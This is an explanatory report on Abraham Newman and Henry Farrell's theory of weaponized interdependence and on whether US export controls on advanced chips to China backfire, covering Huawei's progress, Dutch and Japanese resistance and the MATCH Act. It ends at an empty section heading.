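# Abraham Newman on the risks and blowback of US chip export controls against China

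## The chip controls and Newman's theory of economic coercion

Abraham Newman is a political scientist at Georgetown University who studies how governments use economic ties to exert pressure. He and Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its authority over central points in global economic networks to spy on or coerce others. In October 2022 the United States used this kind of power against China by imposing export controls on advanced chips used for artificial intelligence and the machines that make them. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. Farrell and Newman have warned of blowback, or harm to the state that imposes a coercive measure. They think the controls may push China to build its own chip industry faster,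 strain US alliances, weaken the networks that give Washington its leverage, and start a cycle of retaliation.

Newman teaches in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and its government department, according to his Georgetown University faculty profile, *Abraham Newman*. He and Farrell wrote *Underground Empire* (2023), a history of how Washington came to use the world economy as a weapon, and almost everything he has published on the chip controls is also joint work. He questions how Washington uses the controls but does not reject them outright, and he was making the same criticism before they existed. In *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'*, Farrell and Newman (2019) wrote that the United States could not keep coercing others and assume nobody would respond. They added that even the Treasury office that runs US sanctions did not always understand the networks it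 was weaponizing.

### How a network becomes a weapon

The theory began as a disagreement with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who made "interdependence" a standard term in the study of world politics. They held that global networks make states dependent on one another, and they expected lopsided ties to even out over time. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued the opposite. A network consists of nodes (banks, firms, computers) and the ties between them. In many global networks, a few nodes have far more ties than the rest, and these hubs tend to grow.

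Several mechanisms push in that direction. Newcomers prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. Many services become more useful as more people use them. A central firm also learns more from its many partners, which gives other firms a reason to stay close to it. Once a hub exists, a challenger must offer something better and persuade many users to move together. One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared dependence on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks wanted cheaper and safer messages, but governments could later use the system for other ends.

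A state with authority over a hub can exploit it by reading the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also deny an adversary the use of the hub, or penalise third parties who let the adversary use it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint, in this sense, is a firm, technology or service that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace.

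To hold either power, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the orders, so geography alone is not enough. Farrell and Newman contrast the internet with finance. So much internet traffic ran through American cables and companies that US intelligence agencies could watch a great deal of it, with or without allied consent. But no US agency had the authority to make American internet companies shut other countries out, so Washington had the panopticon without the chokepoint. It had both in financial messaging, provided that the Europeans agreed. The theory does not extend to markets like oil, where buyers can turn to many sellers and no government can close the market at one point.

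The 2019 article tested the argument on finance and the internet and mentioned chips only in passing, so applying it to semiconductors extends it, but the argument fits fairly well. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, reports that only a handful of firms write the design software, design the chips, build the equipment and run the factories for the most advanced products. Washington also had the institution it needed, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls.

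The location of the hubs is more awkward, because not all of them are in the United States. American factories made 12 percent of the world's chips in 2022 and none of the most advanced ones. US authority comes instead from earlier steps in production, especially design software and machines from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists those three alongside ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Farrell and Newman's theory implies that when hubs are in several countries, their governments have to act together, but the United States acted first and alone in October 2022.

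### The rule of 7 October 2022

The new rule required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them. It also required a licence for the tools used to make advanced chips. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, this covered equipment for making logic chips (processors) of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, working memory at 18 nanometres or finer, and storage memory with 128 or more layers. A smaller number of nanometres marks a newer generation. BIS would review applications for such equipment with a presumption of denial.

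The controls covered people as well as goods. "US persons", a category that includes companies as well as individuals, could no longer support the development or production of advanced chips in China without a licence, even if the tools they worked on were not controlled. Support included servicing machines and arranging shipments. CSIS noted that at least 43 senior executives in Chinese chip firms were US citizens, and they had to choose between their jobs and their American status. The controls quickly affected trade, and Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent in November 2022.

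A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but in chips would now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The rule reached far beyond American exporters because it drew on the foreign direct product rule, a US rule that extends export controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology or software. Suppose that a cloud company in Shanghai orders AI processors from a factory in Taiwan. The seller is Taiwanese, and the chips will never pass through the United States. Under the test that Jones Day's *U.S. Government Issues Sweeping Controls Relating to Semiconductors, Advanced Computing, and China* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, sets out, US law still applies if three things are true:

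- The chip is powerful enough to fall into the controlled class.
- It is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A chip also qualifies if the plant or machine that made it is itself such a product.
- The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer bound for China.

The Shanghai order meets all of them. The processors are of the controlled kind, every high-end chip in the world relies on some American technology, and the delivery address shows that the factory knows the processors are going to China. The Taiwanese factory therefore needs permission from Washington for a sale between two Asian companies, and it should expect a refusal. If a Japanese hospital had ordered the same processors for its own use, the 2022 test would not have covered the sale. Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export-control system from 2010 to 2017, said that every such chip "on the planet"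 is now subject to US controls (quoted in Farrell and Newman, 2023, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*).

The rule gives the chokepoint effect legal force by turning the factory's dependence on American tools into a duty to refuse a Chinese customer. But that duty depends on what the seller knows about the chip's destination, and much of the later rule-making has dealt with chips whose destination was unclear.

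### Later rounds, and the Megaspeed affair

BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since 2022, and not always in the direction of strictness.

- October 2023: BIS extended the controls to more chips and more countries, with effect from 17 November, to close what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as loopholes. The licence requirement now followed Chinese companies abroad, so that a subsidiary in a third country counted as a Chinese buyer.
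- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security added more chipmaking equipment, new foreign direct product rules and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Chinese firms had until then been able to buy it in massive volumes, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.
- January 2025: the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.
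- September 2025: BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, after a bargain with Beijing over chips and rare earths.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls, replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.
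- May 2026: BIS reminded exporters that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports.

These controls still left a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they could not buy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists such third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain that stayed open to China. BIS restricted this access with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies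 with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group and the exporter files reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the bureau's own rule. The Treasury and the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, had just fallen out in public over Megaspeed. This Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Commerce began to investigate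 Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce still had not restricted exports to Megaspeed when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of the delay in November 2026. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

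On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to buy American technology. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A week later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that controls would be "tightened up" if it was confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached Chinese hands, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

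In the terms of the 2019 theory, Washington has had more chokepoint power than panopticon power. It can block a sale by Nvidia, but it knows much less about what happens to a chip in a Malaysian data centre or who is using it remotely. The November rule is meant to compensate by requiring data centres to identify their customers.

### An accidental weapon

In their *Wall Street Journal* essay of September 2023, Farrell and Newman wrote that Washington "stumbled" into the weapon through its measures against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, whereas Sullivan's speech makes the controls sound planned. The sequence of events gives their account a good deal of support. When the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, its stated reason was the evasion of sanctions on Iran. In August 2020 it amended the foreign direct product rule to keep foreign factories from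 supplying Huawei with chips made with US technology. *The United States Announces Export Controls* calls these early efforts "scattershot". By going after one company, officials learned how far American law could restrict a factory in Taiwan. Two years later the Biden administration used the same rule to restrict a whole country's access to advanced chips. "Stumbled" describes 2019 and 2020 better than October 2022, because by then officials knew quite well what the rule could do.

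Farrell and Newman meant their work on weaponized interdependence as a warning, and they were surprised when a Trump official treated it as a playbook. The misreading is easy to understand, because most of the 2019 article explains how hubs confer power, and an official looking for leverage could stop reading before the warning in the conclusion.

Farrell and Newman predicted that states that suffer this kind of coercion, or fear they will be next, would disconnect, hide or retaliate. A state disconnects when it replaces the foreign supplier with its own, as China began to consider after Washington cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018. It hides when it moves its business to channels that the hub's owner can neither see nor block. They gave the example of Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system. It retaliates when it finds a hub of its own and uses it against the country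 that struck first. All three responses depend on whether states and firms judge that the benefits of staying in a network exceed the risks, and each new use of a hub as a weapon raises those risks for onlookers as well as for the target.

Farrell and Newman did not claim to know which response a given country would choose, or how soon. They expected hubs to resist change in the short to medium term and erode slowly after that, which makes the prediction hard to refute over a few years. They were more definite that a faster break could come from US allies. Following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, they judged that the United States had most to fear from its allies defecting, because allies are the ones who control other important hubs or could credibly build substitutes. In 2019 they had European banks and payment systems in mind. In the chip industry, companies such as ASML and Tokyo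 Electron fit the description.

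## How the controls may speed up China's own chip industry

Critics of the controls often warn that they speed up indigenization, in which China replaces American chip suppliers by making the chips itself. In *The New Economic Security State*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Farrell and Newman (2023) granted that it may make sense to hold back China's military AI by controlling specialised chips. But they thought the controls could also set off successful investment in China, "allowing Beijing not just to evade Washington but to outrun it".

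To evade Washington, China needs enough adequate chips that a US ban no longer hurts much, but to outrun it, China would have to build a better industry than the United States and its allies have together. Farrell and Newman did not say how likely either was. They were more worried about how little US officials know. The Biden administration wanted a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Farrell and Newman pointed out that this takes a detailed understanding of each industry, and that BIS did not have the scientific staff to make more than educated guesses about where innovation was heading.

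### How a ban could build a rival

The essay does not explain how controls would strengthen Chinese industry, but its argument holds only if five steps happen in order, and any of them could fail.

1. Washington cuts off the supply of advanced chips. This fails if Chinese companies smuggle the chips in, rent them abroad or buy permitted versions that are nearly as good.
2. Chinese buyers turn to domestic suppliers. They may not, if domestic chips are too weak or too scarce.
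3. Those suppliers gain revenue and experience, and their products improve. Money is little help if they cannot buy the machines to make better chips.
4. China becomes less dependent on the United States. But it may only exchange a dependence on foreign chips for a dependence on foreign machines or memory.
5. The next US control hurts less. This fails if Washington can find another input that China cannot make.

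In this sequence, the US ban on selling chips gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, while the ban on selling chipmaking machines limits what they can make for it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praised the limits on equipment that the US had agreed with Japan and the Netherlands, but argued that sweeping chip bans were hastening China's rise (ITIF 2025). Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also favours letting American companies sell chips in China.

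A chip ban could also help Chinese suppliers by getting many customers to leave a hub together, which is difficult according to Farrell and Newman's 2019 theory. A single Chinese company that left Nvidia would have had to adapt its software to a less common chip on its own. When Washington bars every Chinese company from buying Nvidia's best chips, they all have a reason to switch at once. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press describes Chinese companies that used to prefer American chips but now design their products for Chinese ones. In September 2025, the internet company Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). A company that has already done this work has less reason to return to Nvidia if the ban ends.

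### What Beijing learned from Snowden, ZTE and Huawei

Newman and Farrell have studied Beijing's side of this process with Yeling Tan of Oxford and Mark Dallas of Union College. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues 2025) is their attempt to explain why China stopped treating foreign technology mainly as an opportunity and began to treat it as a danger. Chinese agencies had long disagreed about this. The army and the state planning agency worried about security, while the commerce and foreign ministries wanted the gains from globalization. In the researchers' account, unexpected events, which they call "knowledge shocks", revealed how exposed China was and gave its leaders a way to bring the agencies into line.

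They collected 482,220 articles that Chinese official newspapers published between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "technology" or "science and technology" in the title. These newspapers carry the views of the party-state, and some address officials rather than the public. The researchers tracked how often two groups of terms appeared each month. One group was about technology security and included "network security" and "data sovereignty". The other was about decoupling, or separating China's economy from others, and included "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

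Use of the security terms rose sharply from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American technology companies helped their government spy abroad. Use of the decoupling terms began rising quickly in April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, and jumped again when it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Before 2018, only security-focused newspapers wrote much about decoupling, but afterwards general dailies and business papers did too. *Science and Technology Daily* wrote that China could not go on "begging for alms" to get core technology.

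Newspapers can change their language without any change in policy, so Tan and colleagues also examined documents from China's highest party, legislative and executive bodies. Policy changed after each shock. In 2014 Xi Jinping took charge of a new high-level group on network security, and a network security law followed in 2016. After 2018 official documents focused much more on chokepoints, and in 2021 the legislature called for spending to overcome them.

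The researchers doubt that Xi, who became party leader in late 2012, had wanted self-reliance all along, because he was still calling for more exchange with foreign technology in March 2013 and began to speak about network security only that August, during the Snowden leaks. But he had been in office for just a few months, and his early speeches also praised indigenous innovation, so the timing does not rule this out. Some Chinese strategists also drew on Farrell and Newman's work. ChinAI's *Weaponized Interdependence in Chinese cyberstrategy discussions* translates Chinese writing that refers to their 2019 article.

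### What the 2022 controls could have added

The newspaper data end in December 2021, ten months before the October 2022 rule, so they cannot show the rule's effects. They do show that Beijing was already committed to self-reliance. A defender of the controls could reasonably conclude that the rule did not cause this commitment and that lifting the rule would not end it. But if the researchers are right, earlier American coercion caused much of the commitment, which supports Farrell and Newman's broader argument about how states respond to such pressure.

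Huawei began preparing even earlier. ITIF's *Backfire* traces the company's preparations to 2012, when a House Intelligence Committee report warned of its ties to the Chinese military. Between 2013 and 2020 Huawei more than tripled its research spending in real terms. It also developed an operating system and stockpiled parts. The day after Washington announced the 2019 restrictions, the head of Huawei's chip-design subsidiary wrote that the company had been preparing a "spare tire".

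The 2022 controls probably did more to change the behaviour of Huawei's customers. Chinese internet companies and AI labs had little commercial reason to choose a weaker domestic chip while they could order Nvidia's best. But Beijing has also pushed them away from Nvidia. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, and ITIF cites reports that these included the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. A Chinese company that buys from Huawei may therefore be responding to Beijing's orders as much as to the US controls.

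Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that Beijing wanted to do without American chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. The Trump administration did approve sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025, but the shipments then stalled in "regulatory limbo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, while Beijing kept promoting domestic chips. That makes it harder to see the refusal as only a bargaining move.

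### Huawei's sales and its shortage of chips

Chinese chip companies have gained customers and revenue. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had surged 4,300 percent, though from a very small base. Nvidia had said that its sales forecast for a single quarter would have been $8 billion higher without the US restrictions. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reports that this should give it the largest share of the Chinese market. Huawei's Eric Xu says that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's there, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian technology site ServerNews. This is Huawei's own estimate, and Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China.

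Chinese labs' dependence on Nvidia has fallen more for running AI models than for training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training, the far more demanding process in which a model learns from data. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Huawei's chips could help refine an existing DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

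Huawei also cannot make enough chips. The US Commerce Department estimated China's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put it at 300,000 to 400,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive expected the company to make four to five million chips in 2025, most of them far more powerful. By September 2026 Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a tight supply of components. The increase makes leaving Nvidia more expensive for Chinese companies, but gives Huawei more money to invest.

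### Memory, factories and lithography

If the argument about indigenization is right, each new US control should hurt less than the one before. The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory was a good test because Huawei had by then lived with US restrictions for more than five years, and the control still hurt it. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that in 2025 Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. It would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so on these figures the shortage cut Huawei's potential output by more than half. Huawei has since begun to replace the missing memory with its own design, first in its Ascend 950 AI processors, but it has said little about how much it can produce.

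Manufacturing is a harder problem. Huawei designs its chips but depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them. McGuire believes that SMIC cannot get past the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020. Nobody outside SMIC seems to know its yield, the share of its dies (unpackaged chips) that work, so McGuire assumed a range in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In his generous case, 30 percent of dies work and 75 percent of those survive packaging, so about 22 of every 100 end up in a usable product. In his pessimistic case, the rates are 10 and 50 percent, and only 5 of every 100 do.

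Some of Huawei's apparent progress may have come from Taiwan. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, also made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. McGuire suspects that most or all of Huawei's recent AI chips contain these dies. If so, Huawei has earned revenue from its AI chips, but SMIC has gained much less experience making them.

To move well beyond 7 nanometres, SMIC would want extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. McGuire told ChinaTalk that an EUV machine might be the one thing China could never make for itself. He has since discussed reports of a Chinese prototype in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. Chinese engineers still have to turn a prototype into a machine that can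 run for months in a factory with few faults. If they manage that, they will remove the main obstacle his forecasts rely on. Beijing has so far been unable to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers of advanced lithography equipment, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*.

Huawei is trying to fill the other gaps. Its investment arm has backed at least 100 start-ups, including makers of lithography equipment and of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the process. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Even if the network meets that target, a factory that buys most of its equipment in China can still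 have to stop production because it lacks one imported machine.

### ITIF and McGuire on whether the controls backfired

ITIF argues that the controls made Huawei stronger. The company's share of the global telecoms equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024, and it hired more than 17,000 additional research staff between 2019 and 2024. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales from 2021 to 2024, assuming that the American share of Huawei's operating costs fell from about 33 percent to 15 percent.

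Most of this evidence concerns the 2019 and 2020 measures against Huawei rather than the later controls on AI chips, and some of it suggests that those measures hurt the company. Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 percent by the end of 2024. ITIF emphasizes the high proportion of revenue that Huawei spends on research, but that proportion also rises when revenue falls. Huawei also had help, including about $30 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments for chip plants.

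McGuire instead measures the total computing power each side can produce, multiplying the performance of a company's chips by the number it makes. In late 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, twice his central estimate, it would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. He also says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, which TSMC made. After Washington cut off Huawei's access to TSMC, the company made no AI chips until 2024, by his account, and the new ones compared much less well with Nvidia's.

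Huawei has since moved up the plans McGuire used. He expected it to pass the H200 only with the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now promises the first version of that chip for the first quarter of that year, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), an article from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы. But Nvidia is improving its products too, and says its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance of the previous one for the same electricity, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

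ITIF mainly compares Huawei with its own past, while McGuire compares it with Nvidia, so both could be right. Huawei could become less dependent on American suppliers while falling further behind them. Whether the controls backfired depends on how strong China's industry would be without them, which neither comparison shows. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers and state support than they would otherwise have had, but they have also denied those companies access to TSMC's factories, EUV machines and the best memory. For the most advanced chips, the loss of access looks like the larger effect so far.

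That could change, since McGuire's forecasts stop in 2027 and an industry may take much longer to replace its foreign suppliers. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, he granted that China had caught up in technologies where people thought it could not. He considers chips an exception because the machines are so complicated and China's competitors are so strong. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, however, argues that China has already shown that controls will not impede its capacity to innovate in the longer term.

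China might also get ahead without copying the American approach. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas warned of "mirage" chokepoints, which look strong because American firms dominate a product but fail if the target can reach the same goal without it. Huawei is trying something like this by linking weaker chips into large systems, with up to 100,000 in a single cluster. McGuire accepts that this can work technically but doubts that Huawei can build enough of the systems. He estimated that it could make about 600 of its SuperPods by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a SuperPod contains 8,192 chips and an Nvidia rack only 72. His estimates of total computing power are a fairer comparison, and they still put Huawei far behind, because clusters of weaker chips need even more chips from SMIC.

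## Strain on allies and the loss of US leverage

China's access to chipmaking machines depends on decisions in The Hague and Tokyo as well as in Washington. The Dutch company ASML makes both EUV machines and the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC has used to produce its 7-nanometre chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals before lithography and develop the coating afterwards. Both companies are chokepoints. If Washington had restricted only American equipment makers, Chinese factories could have bought more from their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

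Farrell and Newman object to how Washington has obtained allied help. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, they wrote that the Biden administration put a "friendly gloss on economic coercion" in its dealings with the Dutch. In 2023, they had warned that Cold War habits could lead officials to focus on strangling adversaries and neglect what the United States and its allies could build together. They expected this to get worse if Congress moved export controls from the Commerce Department to Defense, as some Republicans proposed.

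### How the Dutch and Japanese joined in 2023

American pressure on ASML began before the October 2022 rule. In 2019 the Netherlands suspended ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a senior US official had told Dutch diplomats that "good allies" did not sell China such equipment, and that Washington could stop the export of American parts ASML needed. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* cites Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the LeidenAsiaCentre, as saying that the Dutch gave up EUV sales on the understanding that DUV sales could continue, because DUV machines could not make the most advanced chips.

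In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a joint presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking equipment, according to ISDP (2023), a Stockholm think tank. But Washington acted alone first. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons: Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and the Biden administration wanted to show its allies that it would bear the same costs it was asking of them.

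The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some equipment for depositing thin films on silicon. War on the Rocks notes that neither government named China as the target. Chinese companies stockpiled lithography machines and chemicals in the months between the American rule and the allied ones.

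*Hard Then, Harder Now* provides the best evidence that the Dutch had little choice (Lind and Mastanduno 2025). A former Biden official told Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress". The official spoke of "hammers in the background", meaning US rules that could restrict ASML's sales without Dutch consent. This is one unnamed official's account, but it matches the 2019 threat that CEPA describes and supports Farrell and Newman's phrase about a friendly gloss.

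In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Newman said that a government that wants to weaponize a network looks for "a legal channel" through which it can influence a company (Krugman 2026, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*). He was talking about SWIFT, which had Americans on its board and a data centre in Virginia. With ASML, the channel is the American technology in its machines.

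The Dutch also had commercial reasons for resentment. ASML had no representatives at the talks between the two governments, according to Fortune (2023). Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* argued that matching the American rules would cost European companies much more than American ones. It said the rules focused on lithography and deposition, where European companies were strong, and left out etching, where American companies led. It also said American companies had found it easier to get export licences.

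Japan had stronger security reasons to join, because it has a territorial dispute with China and has experienced Chinese economic pressure. In 2023, Farrell and Newman presented its response to that pressure as a model. After China threatened its supply of rare earths in 2010, Japan found other sources and cut its dependence on China from over 90 percent to under 60 percent in a decade. In 2021 it appointed a minister for economic security, and a law backed by about $7 billion followed. Farrell and Newman liked that these institutions had to consider growth as well as security. But Japan balked when US officials wanted to extend the controls to chipmaking chemicals, a major Japanese export.

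### From servicing to the MATCH Act

In April 2024 Washington asked for more, sending a delegation to press the Dutch to stop companies servicing machines that China had already bought, according to Fortune (2024). In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, complained to Congress that other countries were "backfilling", or selling what American companies could not. He threatened unilateral action if they continued, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*. In the summer of 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick alleged that China had obtained EUV technology. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine there and said nobody had shown it any evidence, according to The Economist.

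The largest dispute so far is over the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, Washington would impose the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. The bill covers sales of DUV machines and the servicing of those already in China, where ASML has more than 300 in operation.

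Servicing matters because the ban on new sales may come too late. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

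The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable". Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "too far", partly because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports him saying the Netherlands would try to stop the law from taking effect even if Congress passed it. Critics also point out that Nvidia can still sell some advanced chips to China while Congress tries to stop ASML from selling older machines.

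By early December the dispute had spread beyond the Dutch cabinet. Large EU countries and the European Commission backed the Netherlands (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the MATCH Act could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress.

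This resistance is serious, but it has not yet become the allied defection that Farrell and Newman warned of in 2019. The Netherlands still blocks EUV sales. It objects to losing control over export decisions and says it wants to decide on other exports case by case. Brussels has legal means to retaliate, including a law against economic coercion that EU officials told Farrell and Newman they hoped never to use. In their 2023 essay, the two thought this hope was too optimistic, because a deterrent works only if others believe that its owner will use it.

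### How coercion could wear away a hub

Farrell and Newman think that Washington can lose power by using it. Foreign governments and companies built on American technology because they expected the United States to show restraint. Each time Washington coerces someone, others have less reason to expect restraint, so they look for a second supplier or start to develop their own technology. Those who succeed no longer need American technology, so a threat to cut them off is less effective, and the next customer has more alternatives.

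Farrell and Newman, in *The Enshittification of American Power* (2025), compared the United States to an online platform that attracts users with good terms and then squeezes them once they are locked in. Their examples were military hardware, the dollar and satellite networks. The comparison also explains why US leverage may erode slowly. Allies want more independence but face high costs and technical obstacles, according to Longreads' introduction to the essay.

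The satellite industry offers a precedent. When the United States restricted exports of satellite technology, foreign manufacturers began to design American parts out of their products. The American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to the restrictions, although growing foreign competition could also have contributed.

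Chipmakers would find it much harder to do the same. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment if the plant that produced it, or a major component of that plant, contained even one American chip. A manufacturer can escape such a rule only by removing all of its American technology, which is probably impossible for ASML today. The rule keeps foreign companies within reach of US law for now, but it also rewards anyone who eventually builds a supply chain without American technology.

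### The AI diffusion rule

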